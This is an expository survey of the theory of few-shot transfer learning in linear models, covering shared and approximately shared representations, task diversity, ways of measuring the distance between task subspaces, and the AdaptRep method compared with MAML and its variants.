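# Few-shot transfer when tasks only approximately share a representation: generalisation guarantees and the distance between task representations

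## Tasks, representations and few-shot error

Few-shot learning means learning to predict well on a new task from a small number of labelled examples. For example, a hospital may have a few hundred labelled scans of a rare condition, which is too few to train an image classifier from scratch. The usual remedy is to train jointly on other tasks that have plenty of data, find features of the input that help with all of them, and use the new task's examples only to decide how to weight those features. Practitioners have long done this with neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by keeping the early layers and retraining the last ones on the new task.

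The data-rich tasks are called source tasks, and the new task is called the target task. The representation maps a raw input to a short list of features, and the task-specific predictor is the simple rule, usually a weighted sum, applied to those features. How many examples the method saves depends on how well one representation fits all the tasks. Theorists first worked out the case of a perfect fit, which provides the notation and benchmark for the harder case of an imperfect fit.

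### The linear model

Most of the theory begins with linear regression, because there one can write every quantity down. An input x is a vector of d numbers, a label y is a single number, and task t generates its labels by

y = x^T B w_t + noise.

A superscript T marks a transpose, and T on its own is the number of source tasks. All tasks share the matrix B, which has d rows and k columns, with k much smaller than d. It turns x into k features, B^T x. The vector w_t holds the k weights of task t, and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². Task t is therefore an ordinary linear regression with coefficient vector θ_t = B w_t, and every θ_t lies in the k-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of B. Replacing B with BQ and each w_t with Q^{-1} w_t, for any invertible k × k matrix Q, leaves every prediction unchanged, so learning the representation means finding this subspace rather than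 B itself.

A running example helps to fix the sizes:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d | dimension of the input | 1,000 |
| k | number of features | 10 |
| T | number of source tasks | 500 |
| n_S | examples per source task | 10,000 |
| n_T | examples of the target task | 2,000 |
| σ² | noise variance | 1 |

The inputs in the example have identity covariance, meaning their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The coefficient vectors have length about 1.

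The measure of success is the excess risk, which is the expected loss of the learned predictor on a fresh example minus the expected loss of the best predictor for the task. Under squared loss, even the true θ has an expected loss of σ², which the subtraction removes. The excess risk of a learned vector θ̂ is then the average of (x^T θ̂ − x^T θ)², which equals the squared distance between θ̂ and θ when the covariance is the identity. Some papers include a factor of one half, which changes only constants. In the running example, a predictor that always outputs zero has excess risk 1, so a useful method must have excess risk well below 1.

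### What the target task's own data can do

Suppose the learner ignores the source tasks and fits all d coefficients by least squares to n examples of one task. Label noise gives each estimated coefficient an error with variance of about σ²/n. The d squared errors add up, so the excess risk is about σ²d/n, which is the single-task rate. Given the true B, the learner could replace each x by the k numbers B^T x and fit only k weights, and the same argument would give σ²k/n. With n = n_T = 2,000 the two rates are 0.5 and 0.005, so a shared representation can reduce the excess risk by at most a factor of about 100 here.

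A better single-task method would not close this gap. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that ordinary least squares has exactly the smallest worst-case excess risk of any method when θ may be any vector. With fewer than d examples, that worst-case risk is infinite. The same analysis shows that 0.5 understates the error of learning alone. The formula σ²d/n is exact when the inputs are fixed and the learner is tested on the same inputs it was trained on. For fresh Gaussian inputs the exact value is σ²d/(n − d − 1), which comes to 1,000/999, or about 1.0, no better than always predicting zero. For the ten-feature problem the correction is negligible. The nominal 0.5 is still the fair figure to compare with bounds whose constants are also set to 1.

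Mourtada's optimality result holds when nothing is known about θ. Knowing that θ lies in a particular 10-dimensional subspace is a lot of information, and a learner can get it from the source tasks.

### The bound for an exactly shared representation

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analysed the most direct way of doing so. The learner first chooses one matrix B̂ and T weight vectors together, so as to minimise the total squared error over all n_S T source examples. It then keeps B̂ fixed and fits k new weights to the n_T target examples by least squares. If one B really does serve every task, the excess risk on the target is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

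σ² ( kd/(n_S T) + k/n_T ).

The kd/(n_S T) term is the error from learning B. The matrix has kd entries, and every source example helps estimate them, so the term is divided by the total number of source examples. The k/n_T term is the error from fitting the target's own weights, which would remain even if the learner knew B perfectly.

In their proof, Du and colleagues first bound the squared error of the fitted source predictions, summed over all source examples, by roughly σ²(kd + kT). This is one σ² for each number the joint fit estimates, since B has kd entries and each of the T tasks has k weights. Dividing by the n_S T examples gives an average error of roughly σ²(kd/(n_S T) + k/n_S). The k/n_S term can be absorbed into the target task's k/n_T term, which is at least as large because source tasks have at least as many examples as the target. The remaining step uses the source error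 to bound the target error, and it requires a condition on the source tasks called task diversity.

In the running example, kd/(n_S T) is 10,000 divided by 5,000,000, or 0.002, and k/n_T is 0.005. Their sum is 0.007, compared with 0.5 for learning the target task alone. At the rate σ²d/n, learning it alone would take about 143,000 examples to reach the same error.

These figures are only a rough guide. The theorem multiplies the error from learning B by a factor of about log n_S, and including it raises 0.007 to about 0.023. The theorem also averages over target tasks whose weights favour no direction. For one fixed target, which might lie in the worst direction, Du and colleagues give a bound up to k times larger, which in the example is 0.035 without the logarithm. The comparison with 0.5 still holds. The target sample size n_T has to exceed k only by a constant factor, but each source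 task needs more data, because n_S has to exceed d. The source inputs must also vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary.

The guarantee assumes that we can compute the exact minimiser of the joint objective. B and the weights multiply each other in this objective, so the problem is not convex and a descent method could in principle get stuck. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) still describes the problem's solvability as largely open.

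When the inputs are Gaussian, *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) estimates the shared subspace without a joint fit. It averages the matrix y² x x^T over all source examples and takes the k leading eigenvectors. Labels are larger in magnitude, on average, for inputs that point along the shared subspace, so weighting by y² makes the average larger in those directions. The method works even with a handful of examples per task, too few to learn any single task, as long as the tasks are diverse and their number is of order kd, up to logarithmic factors.

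Their paper also shows that some error in learning B is unavoidable. No method can guarantee a squared subspace error, measured by the angle between the true and learned subspaces, below the order of kd/(n_S T). This error can outweigh the benefit of transfer. They split the target error into the squared subspace error plus k/n_T. If the first term alone exceeds σ²d/n_T, the bound no longer rules out negative transfer, where the learner does worse than it would have done using only the target data. They estimate that a diverse collection of source tasks avoids negative transfer when the pooled source sample is larger than the target sample by a factor well above k². In the running example, the factor is 2,500 and k² is 100.

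### Task diversity

Pooling more examples helps only if they bear on every part of B. Earlier guarantees assumed only that the tasks were drawn independently from some population of tasks. Their error bounds shrank as the number of source tasks T grew, but not as the number of examples per task n_S grew. Du and colleagues point out that no better bound is possible under that assumption alone. If the source tasks are also diverse, the bound shrinks as the total number of examples n_S T grows.

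Diversity is defined using the k × T matrix W = [w_1, ..., w_T], whose columns are the source weights. Its squared singular values measure how much total weight the tasks place on each of k perpendicular directions in feature space. If every w_t has length 1, the k squares add up to T, so their average is T/k. The source tasks are diverse when the smallest square, σ_k(W)², is at least a constant fraction of that average. (This σ_k is a singular value, unrelated to the noise level σ.) In the running example the average is 50. Ten groups of 50 tasks, each group using a different feature, would meet the condition perfectly, with every square equal to 50. Weights drawn at random without a preferred direction meet it with high probability.

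A small example shows what goes wrong when the source tasks do not span the shared subspace. Take inputs in three dimensions, with axes e1, e2 and e3, and let the true subspace be the plane of e1 and e2, so that d = 3 and k = 2. Both source tasks have weights (1, 0), so both coefficient vectors are e1 and the singular values of W are √2 and 0. Every plane that contains e1 fits both tasks perfectly. If the learner chooses such a plane at an angle φ to the true one, and the target task is e2, the best predictor in the chosen plane has excess risk sin²φ. At 90 degrees that is 1, the same as predicting zero. Target data cannot remove this error while the representation stays fixed. More data from the two source tasks cannot remove it either. With noisy labels, the joint fit uses its spare dimension to fit the difference that noise produces between the two estimates of e1, and more examples do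 not make the direction of that difference any less random.

If the second task instead has weights (0, 1), the coefficient vectors are e1 and e2, both singular values are 1, and the two tasks determine the plane. If the two coefficient vectors are only 10 degrees apart, they still determine the plane, but the learner has to infer e2 from the small difference between them. An error in the second vector that points out of the plane then grows by a factor of 1/sin 10°, or almost six, and its square, which enters the excess risk, grows 33-fold. Diversity is therefore a matter of degree, and the weakest direction matters most. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, proved that in linear regression with exact sharing, the strength of the weakest direction determines the best possible rate for learning the subspace.

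Task diversity can also be defined without assuming linearity. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, consider replacing the true representation with another and refitting the predictors on top. They compare the average increase in loss over the source tasks with the increase on the worst possible target. The source tasks are diverse if the worst-case increase is at most a fixed multiple of the average one, plus a small constant. A representation that performs well on diverse source tasks must then perform well on the target too. For linear predictors and squared loss, the definition reduces to the condition on σ_k(W).

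### When sharing is only approximate

Choosing source tasks well may make them diverse, but exact sharing is harder to believe. In the running example, 500 coefficient vectors of 1,000 entries each would ordinarily take 500,000 numbers to describe. Exact sharing reduces this to 14,900, with 9,900 to fix the subspace and 5,000 for the weights. A single task that needs an eleventh feature breaks the assumption, so the assumption becomes less plausible as more tasks are added. Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning*, call it unrealistic for transfer between domains, such as from ImageNet to medical images. Edges and textures may be useful features for both photographs of dogs and X-rays, but the same k features are unlikely to be best for both.

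Small violations of exact sharing matter on the scale of these bounds. Suppose the target's coefficient vector has a component of length 0.1 outside the shared subspace, which accounts for one per cent of the vector's squared length. A learner that keeps the representation fixed cannot recover that component, so its excess risk stays at 0.01 or above however many target examples it has. This floor is higher than the bound of 0.007 under exact sharing, but fifty times lower than the 0.5 for learning the target task alone, so the source tasks are still worth using even though exact sharing does not hold.

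Chua and colleagues therefore replace this assumption with a weaker one. Each task has its own representation, B + Δ_t, where B is a common centre and the change Δ_t has norm at most δ_0, the radius. This norm is one of several ways to measure the distance between representations. The coefficient vector of task t becomes B w_t plus a small deviation, and setting δ_0 to zero recovers the exact model. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin had named mild adaptation of a learned representation to each new task as an important direction for future work. Under the weaker assumption, the purpose of that adaptation is to account for Δ_t. Two questions follow from this assumption, namely how fast the error on the target grows with δ_0, and how large δ_0 can get before a learner would do just as well to ignore the source tasks.

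## How the distance between task representations is measured

Papers on approximate sharing measure the distance between task representations in different ways. Chua and colleagues limit how far a task may change the entries of the representation matrix. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (Duan and Wang, 2023) limits the size of the part of a task's coefficient vector that the central representation cannot reproduce. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (Tian, Gu and Feng, 2023) limits the angle between the task's subspace and a central one. A distance of 0.1 can describe quite different tasks under these definitions, so comparing the papers' error bounds requires some conversion.

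### The three definitions

Chua and colleagues measure the change Δ_t by its Frobenius norm:

B_t = B + Δ_t, with ‖Δ_t‖_F ≤ δ_0.

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so δ_0 is the radius of a ball around B in the space of d × k matrices. The coefficient vector is then θ_t = B w_t + δ_t, where δ_t = Δ_t w_t.

Duan and Wang start from that last expression and do without a separate representation for each task. They require

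θ_t = B w_t + δ_t, with ‖δ_t‖ ≤ δ_0,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The vector δ_t is the coefficient residual. The symbol δ_0 can serve in both definitions because the two bounds agree when the weights w_t have length 1.

Tian and colleagues give each task a matrix B_t with orthonormal columns, meaning that the columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. They set θ_t = B_t w_t and compare subspaces. The matrix B_t B_t^T projects any vector onto the nearest point of task t's subspace, and B B^T does the same for the central subspace. Their distance is

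h = min over B of max over t of ‖B_t B_t^T − B B^T‖_2,

where ‖·‖_2 of a matrix is the greatest length it can give to a vector of length 1. For a given task and centre, this norm is the sine of the largest principal angle between the two subspaces. To find the k principal angles, one computes the singular values of B_t^T B and takes their arccosines. The largest angle belongs to the direction in one subspace that lies furthest from the other. When h is 0 all the subspaces coincide, and when it is 1 even the best centre is at a right angle to some direction in some task's subspace.

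### Rotated bases

Because many matrices B describe the same subspace, subtracting one representation matrix from another compares bases as well as subspaces. If B has columns e1 and e2, and another learner finds the same two features in the opposite order, the Frobenius distance between the matrices is 2, although both allow exactly the same predictors. Similarly, dividing B and Δ_t by 100 and multiplying w_t by 100 changes no prediction but makes ‖Δ_t‖_F a hundred times smaller. Chua and colleagues rule out such rescaling by assuming that the weights have length of order 1. A radius of δ_0 means that some choice of bases brings every task within δ_0 of the centre, though the matrices a learner produces may be farther apart.

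Principal angles do not change when a basis is rotated. If Q is a rotation, then (BQ)(BQ)^T = B Q Q^T B^T = B B^T, so the projection stays the same, and so do the singular values of B_t^T B. Rotating one basis to match the other as closely as possible before subtracting also fixes the raw distance. In *Lecture 4* of a short course on transfer learning, Feng and Tian (2024) list this aligned distance, the distance between projections and the sine of the largest principal angle as equivalent up to constant factors.

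The split of θ_t into B w_t and δ_t is also ambiguous, because any part of δ_t that lies in the central subspace could be moved into B w_t. Chua and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring B^T Σ δ_t = 0, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. When Σ is the identity, δ_t is perpendicular to the central subspace, so its length is the distance from θ_t to that subspace.

### Two planes 10 degrees apart

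Suppose d = 3, k = 2, and the central subspace is the plane spanned by e1 and e2. Task t uses this plane tilted by 10 degrees about e1, which is spanned by e1 and the vector u = cos 10° e2 + sin 10° e3 ≈ (0, 0.985, 0.174).

If B has columns e1 and e2, and B_t has columns e1 and u, then the first column of Δ_t is zero and the second is u − e2. The Frobenius norm of Δ_t is 2 sin 5°, or about 0.174. Rotating the task's basis by 90 degrees within its own plane changes the columns of B_t to u and −e1 and increases the norm to 2.

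The coefficient residual depends on where θ_t lies in the task's plane. If θ_t = e1, it lies in both planes and the residual is zero. If θ_t = u, the nearest point in the central plane is (cos 10°) e2, and the residual is (sin 10°) e3, which has length 0.174.

B_t^T B is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and cos 10°, so the principal angles are 0° and 10°. The subspace distance is therefore sin 10°, again 0.174.

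| Measure | Task with θ_t = e1 | Task with θ_t = u |
|---|---|---|
| ‖Δ_t‖_F, bases aligned | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| ‖Δ_t‖_F, task's basis rotated by 90° | 2 | 2 |
| Length of the coefficient residual | 0 | 0.174 |
| Sine of the largest principal angle | 0.174 | 0.174 |

Of these measures, only the residual reflects how much a learner loses by keeping the central plane fixed. With identity covariance and unlimited target data, the excess risk is 0 for the task e1 and 0.174², or about 0.03, for the task u.

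The centre is fixed in the table. With one source task in each plane, the best centre would be the plane halfway between them, 5 degrees from each, and h would be 0.087.

### Converting one measure into another

A bound on Δ_t implies a bound on the residual δ_t = Δ_t w_t, since ‖Δ_t w_t‖ is at most ‖Δ_t‖_F ‖w_t‖. Conversely, Tian and colleagues point out that a matrix with a single nonzero column can represent any residual. In a rotated basis where the first entry of w_t is ‖w_t‖ and the rest are zero, the matrix with first column δ_t/‖w_t‖ and zeros elsewhere maps w_t to δ_t and has Frobenius norm ‖δ_t‖/‖w_t‖. In the original basis, this matrix is δ_t w_t^T/‖w_t‖². When the weights have length 1, the definitions of Chua and colleagues and of Duan and Wang therefore admit the same coefficient vectors.

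Data from a regression task with one output give information about B_t only through a single vector, θ_t. Suppose all ten columns of the representation in the running example turn by 10 degrees, each in a new direction perpendicular to the rest. The Frobenius norm of the change is √10 × 0.174, or 0.55. For a task with weights of length 1, however, a change of size 0.174 in one column has exactly the same effect.

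To convert a subspace distance into a residual, Tian and colleagues use a standard lemma that supplies a rotation R_t with ‖B_t − B R_t‖_2 ≤ √2 h. They then write

θ_t = B(R_t w_t) + (B_t − B R_t) w_t.

The last term, the residual, has length at most √2 h ‖w_t‖. In the example, this bound is 0.246 and the actual length is 0.174. The factor √2 appears because R_t w_t must have the same length as w_t. Without that restriction, the nearest point of the central subspace lies within h‖θ_t‖ of θ_t.

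Converting residuals back to angles requires dividing by the length of the coefficient vector. Since the data of task t determine only θ_t, any k-dimensional subspace that contains θ_t can serve as the task's representation. The one closest to the centre tilts the central subspace in a single direction, just far enough to include θ_t. If δ_t is perpendicular to the central subspace, the sine of that tilt is ‖δ_t‖/‖θ_t‖. A task with a coefficient vector of length 1 and a residual of 0.1 then has a subspace distance of 0.1. A task whose coefficient vector has length 0.1 and is perpendicular to the central subspace has the same residual but a subspace distance of 1.

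For prediction, the residual seems the fairer description of the weak task. Using the central subspace adds an excess risk of 0.01 for either task, and the weak one hardly needs help anyway. The effect is reversed for strong tasks. With h = 0.1 and a coefficient vector of length 5, the residual can reach 0.5 and the excess risk 0.25. Tian and colleagues allow for this by letting the lengths vary between tasks, and the part of their error bound due to h is proportional to ‖θ_t‖. Most other papers on shared representations assume lengths of order 1, which removes the distinction.

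### Distance in parameters and distance in predictions

These definitions measure distance between coefficients, but excess risk depends on the distance between predictions. The two distances coincide only when the input covariance Σ is the identity. In general, changing a coefficient vector by δ changes the predictions by δ^T Σ δ in mean square, so each direction is weighted by the variance of the inputs along it. The two distances can therefore rank tasks differently.

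Suppose the inputs have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variance 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. Task A differs from the centre by 0.2 in its first coefficient, and task B differs by 1 in its second. B is five times as far from the centre as A when distance is measured in parameters. However, A's deviation produces a squared prediction error of 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, and B's produces 1² × 0.01 = 0.01, so A is four times as far as B by this measure.

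The condition number of Σ, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, limits how far the measures can disagree. For two deviations of equal length, the squared prediction errors differ by at most this factor, which is 100 here. Duan and Wang, and Tian and colleagues, both assume that the eigenvalues lie between fixed constants, so the choice of measure affects only the constants in their bounds. Chua and colleagues keep Σ in their formulas. Their example of a frozen representation that fails relies on inputs for which the shared part of the coefficients is longer than the deviation but contributes less to the prediction.

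Angles also depend on the scale of the inputs. In the example of the two planes, suppose someone records the third coordinate in a unit ten times smaller. Its values become ten times larger and its coefficients ten times smaller, so every prediction stays the same, but the angle between the planes falls from 10 degrees to 1. If all tasks have the same known covariance, whitening removes this dependence. It replaces x with Σ^{-1/2} x and θ_t with Σ^{1/2} θ_t, so that the length of a deviation equals its root-mean-square effect on predictions. When covariances differ between tasks, no single rescaling does this for all of them.

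### Worst task, average task and rank

Because δ_0 and h are maxima over tasks, one unusual task can determine them. Suppose that 499 of the 500 source tasks in the running example share a subspace exactly, and the last task's subspace differs from it by 30 degrees in one direction. The centre that minimises the maximum angle lies halfway between the two subspaces, 15 degrees from each, so h = 0.26. If the centre is instead the majority's subspace, the average squared sine is 0.25/500 = 0.0005, and its square root is 0.022. A learner that pools the data could therefore do very well despite the large h.

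An average distance would give little information about any particular target task, whereas a maximum covers every target that lies within the same distance of the centre. Duan and Wang, and Tian and colleagues, keep the maximum but take it over a group of similar tasks, and allow a small fraction of tasks to fall outside the group as outliers. The same tasks can then be described in more than one way, as Duan and Wang point out for their own definition. For example, the same 500 tasks have h = 0.26 with no outliers, or h = 0 with one outlier.

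The lengths of the deviations also don't determine how many directions they span. Five hundred residuals of length 0.2 might all lie along a single eleventh feature, in which case a representation with k = 11 would fit every task exactly. Or they might point in 500 unrelated directions, and no small increase in k would help. Since δ_0 is 0.2 in both cases, some papers measure the rank of the deviations instead of their size.

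### Estimating the distance from data

The definitions use the true coefficient vectors and the true centre, which the learner does not know. Replacing them with estimates makes tasks look further apart than they are. In the running example, least squares on one source task's 10,000 examples estimates the coefficient vector with a squared error of about σ²d/n_S, or 0.1, nearly all of it outside the ten-dimensional central subspace. A task whose true residual is 0.1 therefore appears to have a residual of about 0.33.

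The learner can subtract the average contribution of the noise, which is predictable. But even if the learner knew σ² and the central subspace, the corrected estimate of the squared residual would have a standard error of about σ²√(2d)/n, which is 0.0045 for a source task and 0.022 for the target task with its 2,000 examples. The true value is 0.01, so a rough estimate is possible for the source tasks but not for the target, where it would be most useful.

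Duan and Wang describe a more basic obstacle in a simpler problem, estimating the means of many Gaussian distributions from n observations each. Any estimate of δ_0 has an error of order 1/√n. The squared error of their method is never larger than about 1/n, so a bound computed from the estimated δ_0 would be too imprecise to be useful. The method does not need the value of δ_0 to benefit when it is small, so a learner can gain from similarity between tasks even when it cannot estimate that gain from the data.

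Some recent methods compare the coefficients of pairs of tasks. *Testing relevant difference in high-dimensional linear regression with applications to detect transferability* (2025) tests whether a source task and the target have the same regression coefficients, to decide whether the source is suitable for transfer. *Cascaded Transfer* (2026) links tasks in a tree according to their distances, and one distance it considers is between the tasks' ridge-regression (regularised least-squares) fits. Requiring tasks to have the same or similar coefficients is much stricter than requiring them to share a representation. For example, tasks with coefficient vectors e1 and e2 are √2 apart, but both vectors lie in the same plane, so the tasks can share a two-dimensional representation exactly.

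Least-squares estimates are noisiest in the directions where the inputs vary least, which can tilt the subspace extracted from them. Cai and colleagues give an example in which the tasks share a representation exactly, yet adding more tasks never removes the tilt. They correct it by whitening the estimates before extracting the subspace. For two subspaces that are close, Besson, Dobigeon and Tourneret (2013), in *Joint Bayesian Estimation of Close Subspaces from Noisy Measurements*, obtained more accurate angles by estimating both together than by extracting each separately. *Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)* (2022) uses resampling based on random rotations to estimate the largest angle between a true subspace and its estimate, which helps in judging whether an observed difference could be noise.

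These last two methods use signals or blocks of data that each reveal several directions, whereas a regression task reveals only one. Fine-tuned neural networks also provide several. Magakyan, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning*, fitted a separate low-rank adapter to each task. Each adapter is a product of two thin matrices, added to a network's fixed, pretrained weights. If U_i and U_j are orthonormal bases for the column spaces of two adapters of rank k, their similarity score is ‖U_i^T U_j‖_F/√k, the root-mean-square cosine of the principal angles between those spaces. The score was relatively high for pairs of tasks that seem alike, such as counting the letters in a list and counting the numbers in it.

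This score averages over all the angles, while h depends on the largest. If two adapters of rank 8 agree in seven directions and are perpendicular in the eighth, the score is 0.94 and the sine of the largest angle is 1. At that rank, the score must be at least 0.9994 to guarantee that the sine of the largest angle is at most 0.1.

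## Finding a starting representation and adapting it

If every task has a good representation within δ_0 of a common centre, a learner can look for that centre in the source data and then move a short way from it to suit the target. Chua and colleagues' procedure, AdaptRep, does this with a source phase that produces a starting representation and a target phase that adapts it to the target's examples.

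### The source phase

In the source phase, the learner chooses one starting representation for all tasks. For each source task it also chooses a predictor and a representation no further than δ_0 from the start. It makes all these choices together, so as to minimise the average loss over the source examples. In the linear model, with the inputs of task t as the rows of a matrix X_t and its labels in a vector y_t, the problem is to minimise

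(1/(2 n_S T)) Σ_t ‖y_t − X_t (B + Δ_t) w_t‖², with ‖Δ_t‖_F ≤ δ_0 for every t,

over B and all the Δ_t and w_t. The joint fit that Du and colleagues analysed differs only in leaving out Δ_t. Chua and colleagues call it the frozen objective, because the representation stays the same for every source task.

| | Frozen objective | AdaptRep |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all tasks | B | B |
| Free for each task | w_t | w_t and Δ_t |
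| Prediction for input x | x^T B w_t | x^T (B + Δ_t) w_t |
| Limit on each task's change | Δ_t = 0 | ‖Δ_t‖_F ≤ δ_0 |
| Kept for the target task | B | B |

The two objectives are identical when δ_0 = 0. If δ_0 is very large, each task can fit its own regression whatever B is, so the source data no longer determine B.

A small example has d = 2, k = 1 and two source tasks with coefficient vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and unlimited data. The best frozen representation is the first axis, which leaves an excess risk of 0.01 on each task. If the weights are fixed at 1 and δ_0 = 0.1, AdaptRep also finds the first axis, B = (1, 0), but adapting to each task corrects the remaining difference of 0.1, so the excess risk is zero. If δ_0 is 0.2 instead, B = (1, b) fits both tasks perfectly for any b between −0.1 and 0.1. A radius larger than the tasks require therefore leaves the centre less well determined.

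### Why the linear version has two penalties

The example fixed the weights at 1 because, when the weights are free, a limit on Δ_t alone rules out nothing. The learner can meet the limit by shrinking B and Δ_t and scaling up w_t to compensate.

Chua and colleagues therefore drop the hard limit in the linear model and add two penalties for each task:

(λ/2) ‖Δ_t‖_F² + (γ/2) ‖w_t‖².

To see what the two penalties do together, fix the residual δ_t that a task needs. For a given w_t, the smallest Δ_t that produces it has norm ‖δ_t‖/‖w_t‖, so the penalties add up to

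λ‖δ_t‖²/(2‖w_t‖²) + γ‖w_t‖²/2.

Increasing ‖w_t‖ reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at ‖w_t‖² = √(λ/γ) ‖δ_t‖, where it is √(λγ) ‖δ_t‖. The two penalties therefore amount to a single penalty on the length of the product Δ_t w_t.

Chua and colleagues set γ = δ_0² λ, so the penalty for producing a residual of length δ_0 is smallest when the weights have length 1. With δ_0 = 0.1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 when the weights have length 1 and about 0.5 when they have length 10 or 0.1.

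The equivalence is not quite exact, because w_t also determines B w_t, so its length may not be the one that minimises the total penalty. The proof still holds because it needs only the penalties to add up to at least √(λγ) ‖δ_t‖.

### Adapting to the target task

After source training, the learner discards every Δ_t and w_t and replaces the columns of B with an orthonormal basis B_0 of the same subspace. It then fits new weights w for these features and a small residual Δ. Fitting only the weights, with B_0 frozen, would be a convex problem that gradient descent would solve. Adapting the representation as well makes the problem nonconvex, because it involves optimising the product (B_0 + Δ)w. Chua and colleagues arrange the parameters so that the nonconvex part is negligible.

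They place two copies of B_0 side by side in a d × 2k matrix A = [B_0, B_0], and give them opposite weights w_0 = [u, −u], where u is any vector of k numbers with length 1. The copies cancel, so A w_0 = 0 and the model initially predicts zero for every input. The learner then adjusts a d × 2k matrix Δ and a vector w of 2k numbers, both starting at zero, and a fixed factor β scales the output. The model's coefficient vector is

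β(A + Δ)(w_0 + w) = βAw + βΔw_0 + βΔw.

The first term refits the weights on the learned features, and the second adds a residual. Both are linear in the parameters, and only the cross term βΔw multiplies two unknowns.

The learner keeps the parameters within the limits ‖Δ‖_F ≤ c_1/β and ‖w‖ ≤ c_2/β, which shrink as β grows. Since A lengthens a vector by at most √2 and w_0 has length √2, the three terms have lengths of at most

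√2 c_2, √2 c_1 and β × (c_1/β) × (c_2/β) = c_1 c_2/β.

With c_1 = 0.1 and c_2 = 1, the first two limits are 1.41 and 0.14 for any β. The limit on the cross term is 0.1 when β = 1 and 0.001 when β = 100. Therefore, for large β the model is almost linear in Δ and w, and the squared loss of a linear model is convex.

A single copy of B_0 would not work as well. With zero weights, the model would also start at zero, but Δ would be multiplied by zero, so the loss would have no gradient with respect to Δ. With nonzero weights, the initial prediction would grow in proportion to β. Chua and colleagues take the doubled start from research on the neural tangent kernel, a theory of networks whose parameters stay close to their initial values. Doubling does not restrict what the model can represent. If w = [a, a]/β and Δ = [D, −D]/β, the cross term cancels and the coefficient vector is 2B_0 a + 2Du,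 which can be any combination of features and residual.

The learner fits the parameters by projected gradient descent, scaling back Δ or w whenever a gradient step pushes it past its limit. The loss is not convex, so a tangent can rise above it, but only by an amount of order 1/β. Chua and colleagues use this bound to prove that the iterate with the lowest training loss comes close to the minimum within the limits. Halving the remaining optimisation error takes about twice the β and four times as many steps.

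In the linear model, a learner could avoid all this by optimising B_0 w + δ directly, with limits on the lengths of w and δ, because that problem is already convex. The product form is useful because it resembles fine-tuning a neural network, where the features and the final layer change together. Chua and colleagues use the same construction for two-layer networks.

The constants c_1 and c_2 determine how far the learner may adapt. Setting c_1 = δ_0 allows for the target's own deviation but not for correcting errors in B_0. A larger c_1 also allows those corrections, but the learner then fits more noise. If c_2 = 0 and c_1 is the length of the target's whole coefficient vector, the learner ignores the learned features and performs about as well as regression on the target data alone.

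### Relation to MAML and its variants

AdaptRep is a simplified version of methods that practitioners already used. The best known is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. Write p for all the parameters of a model at the common starting point, p_t for its parameters after adapting to task t, and L_t for the loss on that task's examples. MAML adapts by one or more gradient steps,

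p_t = p − η∇L_t(p),

on part of the task's data, where η is the step size. It chooses p to minimise the average loss of the adapted models on the rest of the data. To improve p, MAML has to differentiate through the adaptation steps, which takes a lot of memory when there are many of them.

Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, replaced the gradient steps with a minimisation problem. Their method, iMAML, chooses p_t to minimise

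L_t(p_t) + (λ/2) ‖p_t − p‖²,

so the penalty keeps each adapted model near the start. The gradient with respect to p then depends only on the solution p_t and the curvature of the loss there, and the method does not need to store the path that led to it. Like MAML, iMAML evaluates p_t on held-out examples.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Meta Learning via Minibatch Proximal Update*, used the same penalised problem without held-out examples. Their method, Meta-MinibatchProx, minimises the sum of the penalised losses jointly over p and all the p_t. The gradient with respect to p is the average of λ(p − p_t), so each update moves p towards the average of the adapted models. They also show that a single MAML step exactly solves the penalised problem if one replaces the loss with its linear approximation at p and sets λ = 1/η.

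| Method | How a task adapts | What keeps it near the start | Data that determine the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | One or more gradient steps | The small number of steps | Held-out examples |
| iMAML | Penalised minimisation | Squared-distance penalty | Held-out examples |
| Meta-MinibatchProx | Penalised minimisation | Squared-distance penalty | All of the task's examples |
| AdaptRep | Constrained minimisation | Radius δ_0, for the representation only | All of the task's examples |

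AdaptRep is closest to Meta-MinibatchProx, but it replaces the penalty with a hard limit and does not constrain the predictor. The linear version has a penalty again, but it pulls w_t towards zero rather than towards a common starting value. Chua and colleagues describe AdaptRep as MAML-like, but their guarantees do not directly apply to MAML, which takes gradient steps on the source tasks and uses held-out examples to choose the starting point.

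### Whether to split each task's data

Holding out some of the source examples reproduces the situation on a new task, where the learner adapts to some examples and then has to predict others. But neither part of the training then uses all the data. Chua and colleagues do not split the data, and they cite *How Important is the Train-Validation Split in Meta-Learning?* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) as a reason.

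Bai and colleagues studied a simpler problem in which each task's coefficient vector lies near a common vector, which the learner estimates. When the tasks are not assumed to follow a linear model, the expected loss with each task's data split into training and validation sets equals the loss on new tasks, so it is the right quantity to minimise. Without splitting, the vector that minimises the expected loss may not minimise the loss on new tasks, as Bai and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about this bias using information theory.

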